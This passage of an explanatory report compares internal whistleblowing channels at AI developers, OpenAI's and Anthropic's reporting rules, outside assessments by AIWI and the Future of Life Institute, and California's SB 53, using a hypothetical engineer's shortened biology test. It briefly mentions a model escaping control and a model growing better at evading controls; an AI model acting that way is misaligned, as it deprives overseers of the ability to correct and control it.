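4. The investigator or another suitable team tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and settles the outcome with the appropriate manager.
5. The reporter gets an update within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and hears when the case is over.
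6. In some cases, including those about retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include gaps in the company's launch processes, and the engineer's 140 missing tasks fit that description well. OpenAI prefers that staff start with ordinary discussion, because judging these concerns takes a lot of background knowledge, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

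Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. They may conclude that suitable people are already making the decision and escalate it no further, or they may take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI says Compliance will help ensure "timely consideration" of concerns, but it states the two-day and 30-day targets and the conflict check only for misconduct. If the engineer alleges that her team lead deliberately hid the missing tasks, the misconduct procedure sets a target date for an update, but the launch is nine days away, so that date could fall three weeks after it. She could instead report a safety concern without accusing anyone, but then she would have no date for an update.

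In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out another internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The engineer is worried about a decision people made, not a model's behavior, so she would probably still need the older policy.

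### Whether the decision-makers knew enough

In the safety review, Compliance tries to find out only whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information. The review is not a formal investigation, according to OpenAI, and nobody has to determine whether the decision was correct.

This could work well for the engineer, because the summary for management left out the change of plan. The people deciding on the launch think the team ran the test as designed. Compliance could correct that in an afternoon by making sure they know the test covered 260 of 400 tasks, with one attempt at each.

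If the summary had mentioned the 260 tasks and the leaders had approved the launch anyway, Compliance could have closed the case, even though the leaders might have badly misjudged the danger.

The narrow approach avoids several problems. If five biologists split three to two over whether 260 tasks are enough, a compliance officer can't settle the question any better than they can, and an investigation would put some of them under suspicion for holding an honest opinion. Colleagues who expected interviews and document searches after every disagreement might stop disagreeing in writing. If filing a report forced a new decision, anyone who lost an argument could hold up the launch. An outsider can much more easily check who knew what, and doing so helps with the problem Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found, that groups often fail to pool what their members know.

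But well-informed people can all be wrong in the same direction, especially if they have worked toward the same launch for months and own shares in the company. The experts Compliance consults might also come from the team that cut the test short, since the policy doesn't require anyone to check them for conflicts of interest.

The engineer claims that 260 tasks don't provide enough information about the model. To decide whether the leaders had enough information, the reviewers would therefore have to decide whether the test was adequate, a technical question the procedure was meant to leave to others. The reviewers could avoid that question by counting the leaders as informed once they had read that the test had 260 tasks, but then the engineer would never get an answer to her argument.

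OpenAI does not promise employees who raise concerns written reasons for its decision or a chance to appeal, and it warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives employees who dissent both written reasons and an appeal, without treating anyone as a suspect.

Its earlier policy (OpenAI, 2024) gave a dissenter even less. It sent concerns about research plans and launches back to the teams responsible for them, so the engineer's objection could have ended up with the people she was objecting to. In its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company indicated that the policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific rule. An employee would probably not have inferred this from the three-page text.

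### Good faith and retaliation

OpenAI's policy protects people who report in good faith. Someone raising a safety concern meets this standard if they reasonably believe the matter needs more attention. They don't have to be right or show that the model is dangerous, but they lose protection if they report something they know to be false or misleading.

In 2024, OpenAI also promised protection "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated", but the 2026 text doesn't include those words. An honest mistake should still count as a reasonable belief, but a hostile manager could argue that no competent tester would have worried about 140 tasks. The engineer can prepare for that argument by writing down, on the day she reports, what she saw and why it troubled her.

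OpenAI's policy defines retaliation fairly broadly, covering any adverse action taken because someone used the policy and any action meant to discourage people from raising concerns. It excludes honest feedback and performance management, which is harder to judge. OpenAI needs some exclusion, since otherwise an employee who expected a deserved bad rating could block it by filing a report first. But a manager who wants to punish an employee quietly is likely to do it through the employee's rating.

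OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that demotions and negative reviews can count as retaliation under its policy. Whether a particular demotion or review is retaliation depends on the manager's motive, which an investigator has to infer. Suppose an engineer reports a concern and then gets a negative review. The investigator could check whether her manager had written down the same criticism before she reported the concern, whether he gave better ratings to colleagues who did similar work, and whether he knew that she had reported it. If she used the Integrity Line anonymously, he can say he didn't know, and she may find it hard to prove otherwise.

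Dismissals raise the same problem. OpenAI said it fired three employees in autumn 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, while the employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

### Going outside without asking

Under the 2026 policy, staff may report at any time to outside authorities, including regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress and the California Attorney General, so they don't have to try the Integrity Line first or wait for it to answer. They also don't have to tell OpenAI beforehand, and the company promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith.

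In the institute's survey, OpenAI chose the broadest option for protecting external disclosures, and the question gave accredited journalists as an example of an outside party. But OpenAI's note on its answer referred only to government agencies. In the policy's appendix for the European Union, the company acknowledges that the law there may protect disclosures to the press or civil society groups in limited circumstances.

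OpenAI counts taking its documents outside its IT systems as misconduct, "unless protected by law". If the engineer emails the test log to her private account to show a regulator, she is relying on that exception, so she would be wise to ask a lawyer before copying anything. It may be safer to tell the regulator that the log exists and who keeps it, and let officials request it.

### How anonymous messages go both ways

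A modern integrity line lets an anonymous reporter and an investigator exchange messages. In the usual design, the reporter fills in a web form without giving a name or email address, and the system issues a case number and a password. If the investigator posts a question, the reporter can log in later to read and answer it.

OpenAI promises to send all its questions to anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. The company may ask for more details or a meeting, and the reporter can decline.

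An anonymous report is more useful when investigators can ask the reporter questions. An expert could ask the engineer which tasks the team skipped and whether anyone chose to skip them because they were hard. Follow-up questions also let a nervous reporter start cautiously. The law firm Hogan Lovells cites research in the *Harvard Business Review* suggesting that some employees send a first report with few details to see whether anyone will talk to them, and hold back the rest until someone does. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. If Compliance closed such a report without asking a friendly question, it could miss the reporter's best information.

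But every useful answer reveals something about the person who wrote it. Under the decision rule, with B at 50 and C at 40 as before, an anonymous report with a 3% chance of success wasn't worth a 5% risk of retaliation. If answering questions doubles that chance to 6%, p × B rises to 3, and the engineer should be willing to answer as long as the risk stays below 3/40, or 7.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points higher than before.

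In a small team, a little information may be enough for a manager to suspect who filed an anonymous report. Six people knew about the shortened test, so if the manager has no other clues, each has a one-in-six chance (about 17%) of being the reporter. But the engineer followed OpenAI's advice and raised her doubt in ordinary discussion first. If that makes her five times as likely to have reported it as each of her five colleagues, the probability that it was her rises to 5/(5+5), or 50%. An employee who may later want to report anonymously therefore has a reason to say nothing in the meeting, which is the opposite of what OpenAI hopes for.

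An employee's answers to follow-up questions can further narrow the list of people who could have filed the report. If she mentions what the team lead said when he stopped the test, and only three people were in the room, the three who weren't there can be ruled out. Phrases she often uses might also identify her, as might a gap in her replies during the week she was on vacation.

OpenAI's promise that it can't use metadata to identify reporters covers only the Integrity Line, so it doesn't extend to an employee's work devices or network. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists internal monitoring for unusual activity among OpenAI's protections against insider threats. The company may never look for visits to a reporting site, but a cautious employee would use her own phone on her own connection.

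OpenAI has also dropped its explicit ban on staff trying to find out who sent an anonymous report. The ban was in the 2024 policy, but the 2026 policy promsimply promises to respect requests for anonymity. The European appendix is stronger, forbidding anyone from sharing information that could even indirectly reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorized staff, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. This would cover the fact that only six people knew. A tester in San Francisco does not have this written assurance, because the appendix applies only to European offices.

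Compliance can reduce the danger by hiding its reason for asking. It could request the completion logs of ten recent tests from several teams, rather than the log of one biology test. It would still find the missing tasks, and the biology team would have no reason to think that one of its members had sent a report.

### An outside assessment of the two versions

AIWI evaluated the 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive, with help from legal scholars and other specialists. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists seven priority problems and initially assesses the new version, which had grown from three pages to 13. The new policy addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations significantly or partially, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI had sent its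 findings to OpenAI's leadership, but the company replied that it was already revising the policy, so the feedback may not have caused the improvements.

| AIWI's concern about the 2024 policy | Position in the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| The Legal team, which has a duty to protect the company, had too much control | Compliance coordinates, but its independence from Legal, HR and executives is unclear |
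| No independent oversight | Safety concerns can reach a board committee, but details of how the board supervises the system are missing |
| No monitoring or public figures | Still none |
| No commitment to keep reporters informed | Two-day and 30-day targets, and possible later checks |
| Unclear whether staff could enforce the protections | Still unclear |
| Confusing rules about what to report and to whom | A separate category and route for AI safety |
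| No documented framework for confidentiality | Consent rules for sharing identities, but only in the EU appendix |

The new policy also has no appeal process. If Compliance tells the engineer that the right people are already deciding, she has no stated right to take her concern to the Safety and Security Committee herself. AIWI found that the policy omits some updates and procedures that California law requires, though it noted that OpenAI might follow them in practice.

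Enforcement could matter most to someone who has lost her job. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning either side can end the job at almost any time. At-will terms may override a promise in a company policy, except where a statute protects the employee. AIWI adds that OpenAI has not ruled out invoking attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers secret. If it did so in a retaliation lawsuit, the engineer might be unable to see what the company said about her report.

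OpenAI described its reporting system more favorably in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey than AIWI did in its reading of the 2024 policy. OpenAI said that the board or its Audit Committee shared responsibility for the system, and that investigators could look into senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Both accounts may be accurate, because AIWI judged the written policy and OpenAI described how it ran the system, but a frightened employee can rely only on the written policy. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do more than it has written down, and calls the 2026 version the most comprehensive policy of any frontier developer.

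AIWI still advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation.

The 90% figure doesn't by itself show that reporting internally is riskier, because most whistleblowers may report internally first. Suppose 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers report internally and 50 go straight to a regulator. If 90 of the internal reporters and 10 of the others suffer retaliation, the risk is about 9% (90/950) for the first group and 20% (10/50) for the second. Internal reporters then make up 90% of the retaliation cases even though their risk is less than half as high. A lawyer's advice may still be useful, since an employee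 can lose a legal protection by choosing the wrong route.

By October, AIWI's founder had become much more critical. In a commentary with two co-authors, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that OpenAI polices its safety staff strictly but not its own behavior. That judgment came after the autumn dismissals and concerns the company's conduct, whereas AIWI's January assessment was based on the wording of a document.

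### Busy hotlines and later lawsuits

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many reports the Integrity Line receives or what happens to them. The best figures on hotlines come from other industries. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which AIWI cites in its campaign for published policies, linked more internal reports to fewer lawsuits and government fines.

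The nearly two million reports came from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems, and dated from 2004 to 2017, according to Kyle Welch's account for NAVEX. The two researchers could not see names or read the text of any report. They could see how much detail people had given, how thoroughly managers had reviewed each report, how long the review took and how it ended. Federal law already required listed firms to have an internal system, as Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* explains, so the researchers compared firms by how actively they used theirs. They used three measures, including the number of reports from employees, and looked at the lawsuits and fines that followed.

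Stubben and Welch summarized an earlier version of the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They expressed them per standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically differ from the average. Firms one standard deviation higher in hotline use had:

| Period | Pending material lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
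|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

A firm that would otherwise have paid $10 million in settlements over three years would pay about $8 million.

The results suggest that a busy hotline is often a sign that people are willing to report, much as Edmondson found with medication errors. Many executives would have seen it as a sign of trouble. Stubben and Welch argue that reports give managers a chance to fix problems before anyone sues. The larger differences over three years fit this explanation, because fixing problems takes time.

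However, the firms that used their reporting systems most were older and more profitable. Internal Auditor quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that firms with rapid growth, weaker governance or weaker internal controls used theirs less. Good management could therefore lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

In an invented example, nobody acts on hotline reports, so the hotlines have no effect. 100 well-run firms have five lawsuits each, and 80 of them have busy hotlines. Another 100 badly run firms have ten lawsuits each, and 20 of them have busy hotlines. Firms with busy hotlines average (80 × 5 + 20 × 10)/100 = 6 lawsuits, and the rest average (20 × 5 + 80 × 10)/100 = 9. The firms with busy hotlines have a third fewer lawsuits only because more of them are well run.

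Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as profitability, but a chief executive's honesty is hard to measure. The link could also run the other way, since executives who know that an inspection would find problems in their accounts may choose not to advertise a hotline. Stubben and Welch raise this possibility for firms that appear to manipulate their reported earnings.

NAVEX, which supplied the data, also stood to gain from the results because it sells hotlines. Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018) discloses that NAVEX paid the article's writer to produce the company's own paper on the study. That article and Welch's account on the NAVEX site both report that busier hotlines were associated with fewer complaints to outside regulators, but Stubben and Welch's summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog reports no association. This doesn't discredit the findings about lawsuits,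 but it is a reason to rely more on the researchers' joint summary than on the sales material.

The study also has little to do with disputes over how to test a model. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources matters such as discrimination and harassment, and 16% concerned business integrity (Fulcrum, 2019). Stopping a biology test at 260 tasks might never lead to a lawsuit or a fine, even if it was a serious mistake. Frontier developers are also growing fast, and in this study hotline use was lower at companies that grew rapidly. An executive at a lab whose integrity line gets few reports therefore can't assume that there is nothing to report.

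OpenAI could publish figures more relevant to the engineer's decision. The most useful would be how many safety concerns Compliance received in a year, how many it sent to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, and how long the people who raised them waited for an answer. It could also publish how often the answer came before the launch and how often a concern changed the plan. If there were only four or five cases in a year, the company would have to combine several years of data so that colleagues couldn't work out who reported what.

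## What other AI developers disclose about their reporting channels

Anthropic's best-documented reporting channel covers fewer concerns than OpenAI's. Staff use it for noncompliance reports, which allege that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches in the first version of the RSP, in September 2023, and had one running the following year. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer through an outside company's website. The address was public, so employees could file reports from their own phones or after leaving the company.

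### Anthropic's noncompliance reports

Anthropic did not publish the detailed rules until December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits the company with being the first AI developer to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That may be too generous, since California's SB 53 took effect two weeks later. AIWI calls the policy "partial" because Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it does not appear to have published since.

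Under the December rules, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. Reports about him went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She sat on the board but was also an executive and the chief executive's sister, so an employee who distrusted the leadership as a whole might not have felt much safer writing to her.

Anthropic revised the rules internally in February 2026 and posted them on March 24. According to Anthropic, the revision added reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. The RSP now lets staff choose between recipients for any report, not just for reports about the officer.

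Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document what it found. The quarterly update for the board includes reports that the company rejected, so directors could notice if the officer was dismissing nearly every report. Anthropic may tell the public about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it doesn't have to.

Some breaches of the RSP would be easy to establish. For example, Anthropic must give its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so sending one to only 150 would be a breach. The engineer's case is harder, because stopping at 260 tasks might not violate the RSP if it never required 400. Anthropic's original RSP relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a broader requirement to make a convincing case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold,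 reasoning that predefined tests can miss new risks. The change may have improved the testing, but it also left employees with fewer specific commitments that they could report as broken.

At Anthropic, the engineer could use the informal route to find out whether her concern counts. She might do better to raise the technical argument when Anthropic asks staff to point out weaknesses in a risk report's methods, which it does before approving the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback with the report, and after making their decision they must pass both to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Her objection could therefore reach the directors without her accusing anyone of a breach, though the RSP does not require anyone to reply to her.

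Anthropic also hires an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The RSP limits this review to procedure, so the reviewer could confirm that somebody investigated a noncompliance report but would not assess whether the investigator reached the right conclusion.

For other concerns, Anthropic lists its general forum and an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services. The list describes only the noncompliance channel as anonymous.

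The RSP also limits non-disparagement clauses, contract terms that forbid someone to criticize the company. Anthropic can still use them, but not in a way that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It also can't forbid them to reveal that a clause exists, which makes it harder to silence people without outsiders knowing. The promise doesn't cancel duties of confidentiality, so a former employee could say publicly that Anthropic tests its models badly, but the promise wouldn't entitle her to publish the test logs.

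### General hotlines at other developers

Most other developers offer a general corporate hotline for complaints about matters such as fraud, harassment and violations of company rules. Its staff may accept a report about a dangerous model, but an engineer can't know whether they would understand it or send it to anyone involved in the model's launch. If a channel explicitly covers AI safety, she at least knows that her concern belongs there.

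The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reviewed what eight developers had disclosed by November 2025. Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy and had not explained why. Its staff can use the channels in Google's Code of Conduct, which bans retaliation and covers the "extended workforce" of people who work for Google without being employees. Google told the institute more about its investigations and their timing, but outsiders can't compare those answers with the internal policy.

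According to AIWI, an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands ranked Google in the bottom three. That result concerns Google in general, so it may not reflect how the company handles a report from a DeepMind researcher.

Meta's Code of Conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the institute could not find the policy. Meta publicly links to an integrity line. The code also describes how the company investigates reports and prohibits retaliation.

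Microsoft's 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework* allows employees to report concerns about the framework, or about AI governance more broadly, through the company's existing general reporting channels. Employees can remain anonymous, and Microsoft promises not to retaliate. The framework does not specify whether an AI expert would read their reports.

xAI had no public policy in November 2025 either. It had said that employees could raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. A shortened test is probably not an imminent threat, and the statement gives no guidance on whom to tell inside the company. xAI described an internal system in its survey answers, including who oversees it and how it protects confidentiality.

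The institute found no public policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing. In its 2014 Code of Ethics, Alibaba tells employees to report violations of the law or company rules to a compliance officer and promises not to retaliate. The code was written for a retail and technology group years before modern chatbots existed. Staff at these companies may still object to launches, perhaps under internal rules that outsiders haven't seen.

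US law requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to let employees complain anonymously about accounting to a board committee. "Accounting" in the table below refers to this route, which would not help someone worried about a biology test. The entries on former staff and contractors come mostly from the November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

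| Developer | Policy public | Anonymous option | AI safety in scope | Route to the board | Former staff and contractors covered | Outcome figures on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly | Yes | Breaches of the RSP | Quarterly updates, and a director can receive reports about the officer | Both | None found |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | If Compliance and its experts escalate | Contractors yes, former staff unclear | None found |
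| Google DeepMind | General code only | Accounting, otherwise unclear | Unclear | Accounting, otherwise unclear | Both | None found |
| Meta | General code only | Accounting, otherwise unclear | Unclear | Accounting, otherwise unclear | Limited | None found |
| Microsoft | General code only | Yes | Yes, through general channels | Accounting, otherwise unclear | Unclear | None found |
| xAI | No | Unclear | Imminent threats, to government agencies | Unclear | Limited | None found |
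| Alibaba | General code only | Accounting, otherwise unclear | Not named | Accounting, otherwise unclear | Limited | None found |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None found |

Someone choosing between job offers could learn a fair amount from the first two rows and very little from the rest. None of the rows includes how often a safety concern changed a launch.

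### AIWI's campaign to publish policies

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. More than 35 organizations and individuals signed, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. AIWI chose six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. It grades each on three levels of transparency:

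- Level 0: the company discloses that it has a policy, with a general promise not to retaliate and a contact address.
- Level 1: the company publishes the policy itself, including who can report what, who investigates and how long it takes.
- Level 2: the company also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as the number of reports, what happened to them and how many reporters later left.

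At the launch, only OpenAI had published its policy. By December 2025, AIWI counted two of the six companies as having published, because it accepted Anthropic's partial policy. The other four remained at Level 0, and no company had reached Level 2.

AIWI stresses that it grades transparency, not quality. A company could reach Level 1 with a terrible published policy, or Level 2 with figures showing that managers often retaliate. AIWI also treats the items listed for each level as examples, not strict requirements. Its description of Level 1 includes an appeal process and a clear statement that employees can enforce their rights. OpenAI's policy has no appeal process and leaves enforcement unclear, but AIWI still placed the company at Level 1.

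In 2021, three quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had first tried to report the problem internally. AIWI expects the share to be at least as high in AI, where researchers argue about technical problems as part of their job. If most concerns are raised internally, developers need to publish their reporting policies so that outside experts can find gaps an engineer might miss. For example, an engineer might accept a policy that sends every report to human resources without considering whether anyone there could judge a biology test.

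Companies also have reasons not to publish their policies. Lawyers have to review an internal document before its release, and critics may seize on a clumsy sentence. A company with a good system might reasonably doubt that publishing its policy would convince anyone. AIWI replies that whistleblowing policies contain procedures, not trade secrets, and that companies such as the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro publish theirs. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% even published statistics about their cases.

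Some AI developers welcomed the campaign, but The Information reported that one developer, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute also tries to assess the quality of whistleblowing policies. Its *AI Safety Index*, a regular report card on AI developers, has used separate indicators for how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and the company's record.

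The Future of Life Institute scores the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on a list of criteria and averages the results. The criteria include whether the policy protects former employees and contractors, whether everyone it protects can easily read it, and whether it explains their right to go to outside authorities. The July edition of the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) also applied the criteria to ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, which scored 8.35.

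| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI in July) | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind's score more than tripled in four months, even though the company still hadn't published a policy. In November, the institute could draw on survey answers in which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI described their systems in more detail. OpenAI's score also rose, although its published policy was the same 2024 text in both editions. These increases may therefore reflect new information or a change in how the institute scored the companies, rather than an improvement in employees' safety between July and November. xAI also answered the survey, but its score fell.

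The average also hides a problem for people outside the company's network. In November, Anthropic and Google both scored 10 for the range of people they protect, but Anthropic scored 0 and Google 2 for how easily those people could read the policy. A former contractor might have had a right to use the channel but no way to look up its rules. OpenAI scored 10 for access but 3 for coverage. Its 2026 policy names contractors, and Anthropic has published its noncompliance rules, so both companies' November scores are out of date.

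The third indicator concerns what has happened to people who spoke up. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that in July 2024 Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. It also records no publicly known case of whistleblowing or retaliation at the company between summer and November 2025. That could mean that Anthropic treated its critics well, that nobody raised anything serious, or that those who suffered for speaking up kept quiet about it.

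The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on governance and accountability. The best grade was a B, and four companies got an F. On a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), the nine grades average just under 1, or about a D. This category has covered company structure as well as whistleblowing, so a company's grade does not reflect its reporting channel alone.

### From a policy to evidence about practice

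When a company publishes its reporting policy, employees can point to the rule it broke if a recipient named in the policy never answers or a manager punishes someone the policy protects. Outsiders can also see when a company removes a protection, as OpenAI did when it dropped its explicit ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. Google DeepMind's policy is internal, so outsiders could not have noticed a similar change there.

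Two companies could publish the same policy and treat people who report concerns very differently. The officer who receives a report might ask an independent biologist to examine it that afternoon, or he might wait until after the launch. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the suspicion that OpenAI's 2024 policy was partly public relations, since the company published it after a damaging row. The timing justifies some skepticism, but only information about actual cases can show how the company handles reports.

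Anthropic could provide some of this information with little extra work, because it already prepares quarterly updates on noncompliance reports for its board. According to AIWI, the company also informally shared some information about the channel's use when it reviewed its RSP with METR. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews, the first such commitment that AIWI found at a frontier developer.

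Such figures would be limited evidence because the numbers would be small. Suppose a lab reports that ten employees raised safety concerns in a year and none suffered retaliation. Even if each had faced a 26% risk, there would be about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) that all ten escaped it, so the result can't rule out a risk of one in four. With 60 reports and no retaliation, the same calculation would put the upper limit on the risk at about 5%, but a lab might need several years to collect that many reports.

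A lab could learn more from ten cases by letting an outside auditor read the files and interview the people involved a year later. The auditor could ask whether an expert examined the concern before the launch, whether the person who raised it was given reasons for the decision, and whether her ratings or assignments had changed since. The lab could combine the answers before publishing them so that nobody could identify her.

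## What the law requires of internal channels and how it treats external whistleblowing

A company can't change a statute the way OpenAI changed its own reporting policy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and forbids them from punishing certain employees for raising certain concerns.

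### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. None of them may retaliate against whistleblowers, but only "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must run the internal channel.

The special protections are for a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer with the shortened biology test almost certainly qualifies. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" one of two things:

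- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from control.
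- The company has broken the law's transparency rules, for instance by failing to follow its own published safety framework or by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The engineer would struggle with the first ground because she doesn't know that the model is dangerous, only that nobody ran the last 140 tasks. The second ground works well if the framework promised the full test. If it promised only "adequate" testing, her best argument might concern the summary of risk assessments that the company must publish when it releases the model, which could be misleading if it hid the shortened test. But that violation would not occur until the release, and SB 53 protects someone who believes that the developer "has violated" the rules. It doesn't mention violations that are about to happen.

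Her protection under SB 53 also depends on whom she tells. The law covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It therefore protects her from the first time she tells her manager about the missing tasks. The text doesn't make clear whether the law protects a post to the whole company, which would reach some of these people along with hundreds of others.

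### The anonymous channel

A large developer's internal channel must meet a few requirements:

1. A covered employee can use it anonymously if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation.
2. The company sends her a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
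4. If she has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person doesn't receive the report.

The quarterly rule should make it harder for a compliance team to bury a report. But the exception keeps a report from an executive only if it accuses him of wrongdoing. If the engineer only disagrees with his judgment, he will receive her report along with the other recipients.

A company could meet all these requirements and still handle her concern badly. SB 53 does not require the investigator to be independent or to understand biology, and it sets no deadline for a decision. The first monthly update, like OpenAI's 30-day update, could come too late for her. The penalty of up to $1 million for developers that break their safety frameworks doesn't apply to those that neglect their internal channels, because that duty is in a different part of the law.

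The standards of belief also differ, since a person needs only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An inexperienced tester who sincerely misreads a result could therefore be entitled to report it and receive monthly updates, yet have no claim under SB 53 if her manager punishes her for reporting it.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still credits the law with requiring a secure channel and making companies tell staff about their rights. Developers must post a notice at work or send one every year. These notices could help the many respondents to AIWI's survey who did not know whether their company had a policy.

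### Who falls outside it

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors as one of these changes.

An older statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, fills part of the gap. As Kodama and Chen explain, it protects every employee in California who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague able to correct it. This includes violations of SB 53. It doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

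| Who reports | What and to whom | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tester on staff | Tells her manager that the company broke its framework | SB 53 and the older statute protect her |
| Product engineer with no safety duties | Tells his manager the same thing | Only the older statute protects him |
| Product engineer with no safety duties | Warns of a grave danger that breaks no rule | Neither law clearly protects him |
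| Contractor running the same biology tests | Reports either concern | Outside SB 53 |
| Biology tester on staff | Warns of a lawful release that might injure 30 people | Below SB 53's threshold |
| Biology tester on staff | Gives the test results to a journalist | A journalist is not a listed recipient |

The product engineer's position seems the hardest to justify. Someone who builds the tools around a model may notice that it has become better at evading controls, and the value of their warning doesn't depend on their job description. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, which could matter to staff working on military or intelligence projects.

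### Proving retaliation in California

Suppose the engineer reports the shortened test and gets a poor rating three months later. If she sues under SB 53, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the rating, even if it was only one of several reasons. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have given her the same rating for legitimate reasons even if she had said nothing.

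Courts don't define that standard as a percentage, but a judge might, for example, treat it as 75%. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager would have given the same rating anyway, the company loses, although it would have won under the usual standard of "more likely than not". The higher standard helps an employee whose manager can describe almost any punishment as performance management.

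A court can also step in early, for example by ordering a company to suspend a dismissal if there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. The order stays in force during an appeal. The judge must consider the chilling effect on the employee's colleagues, which few policies at AI companies mention. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

Starting January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymized information about reports from covered employees. It will cover only concerns that reached the state, but it should give the public its first regular official figures on whistleblowing at frontier developers.

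### The European Union's deadlines and protections

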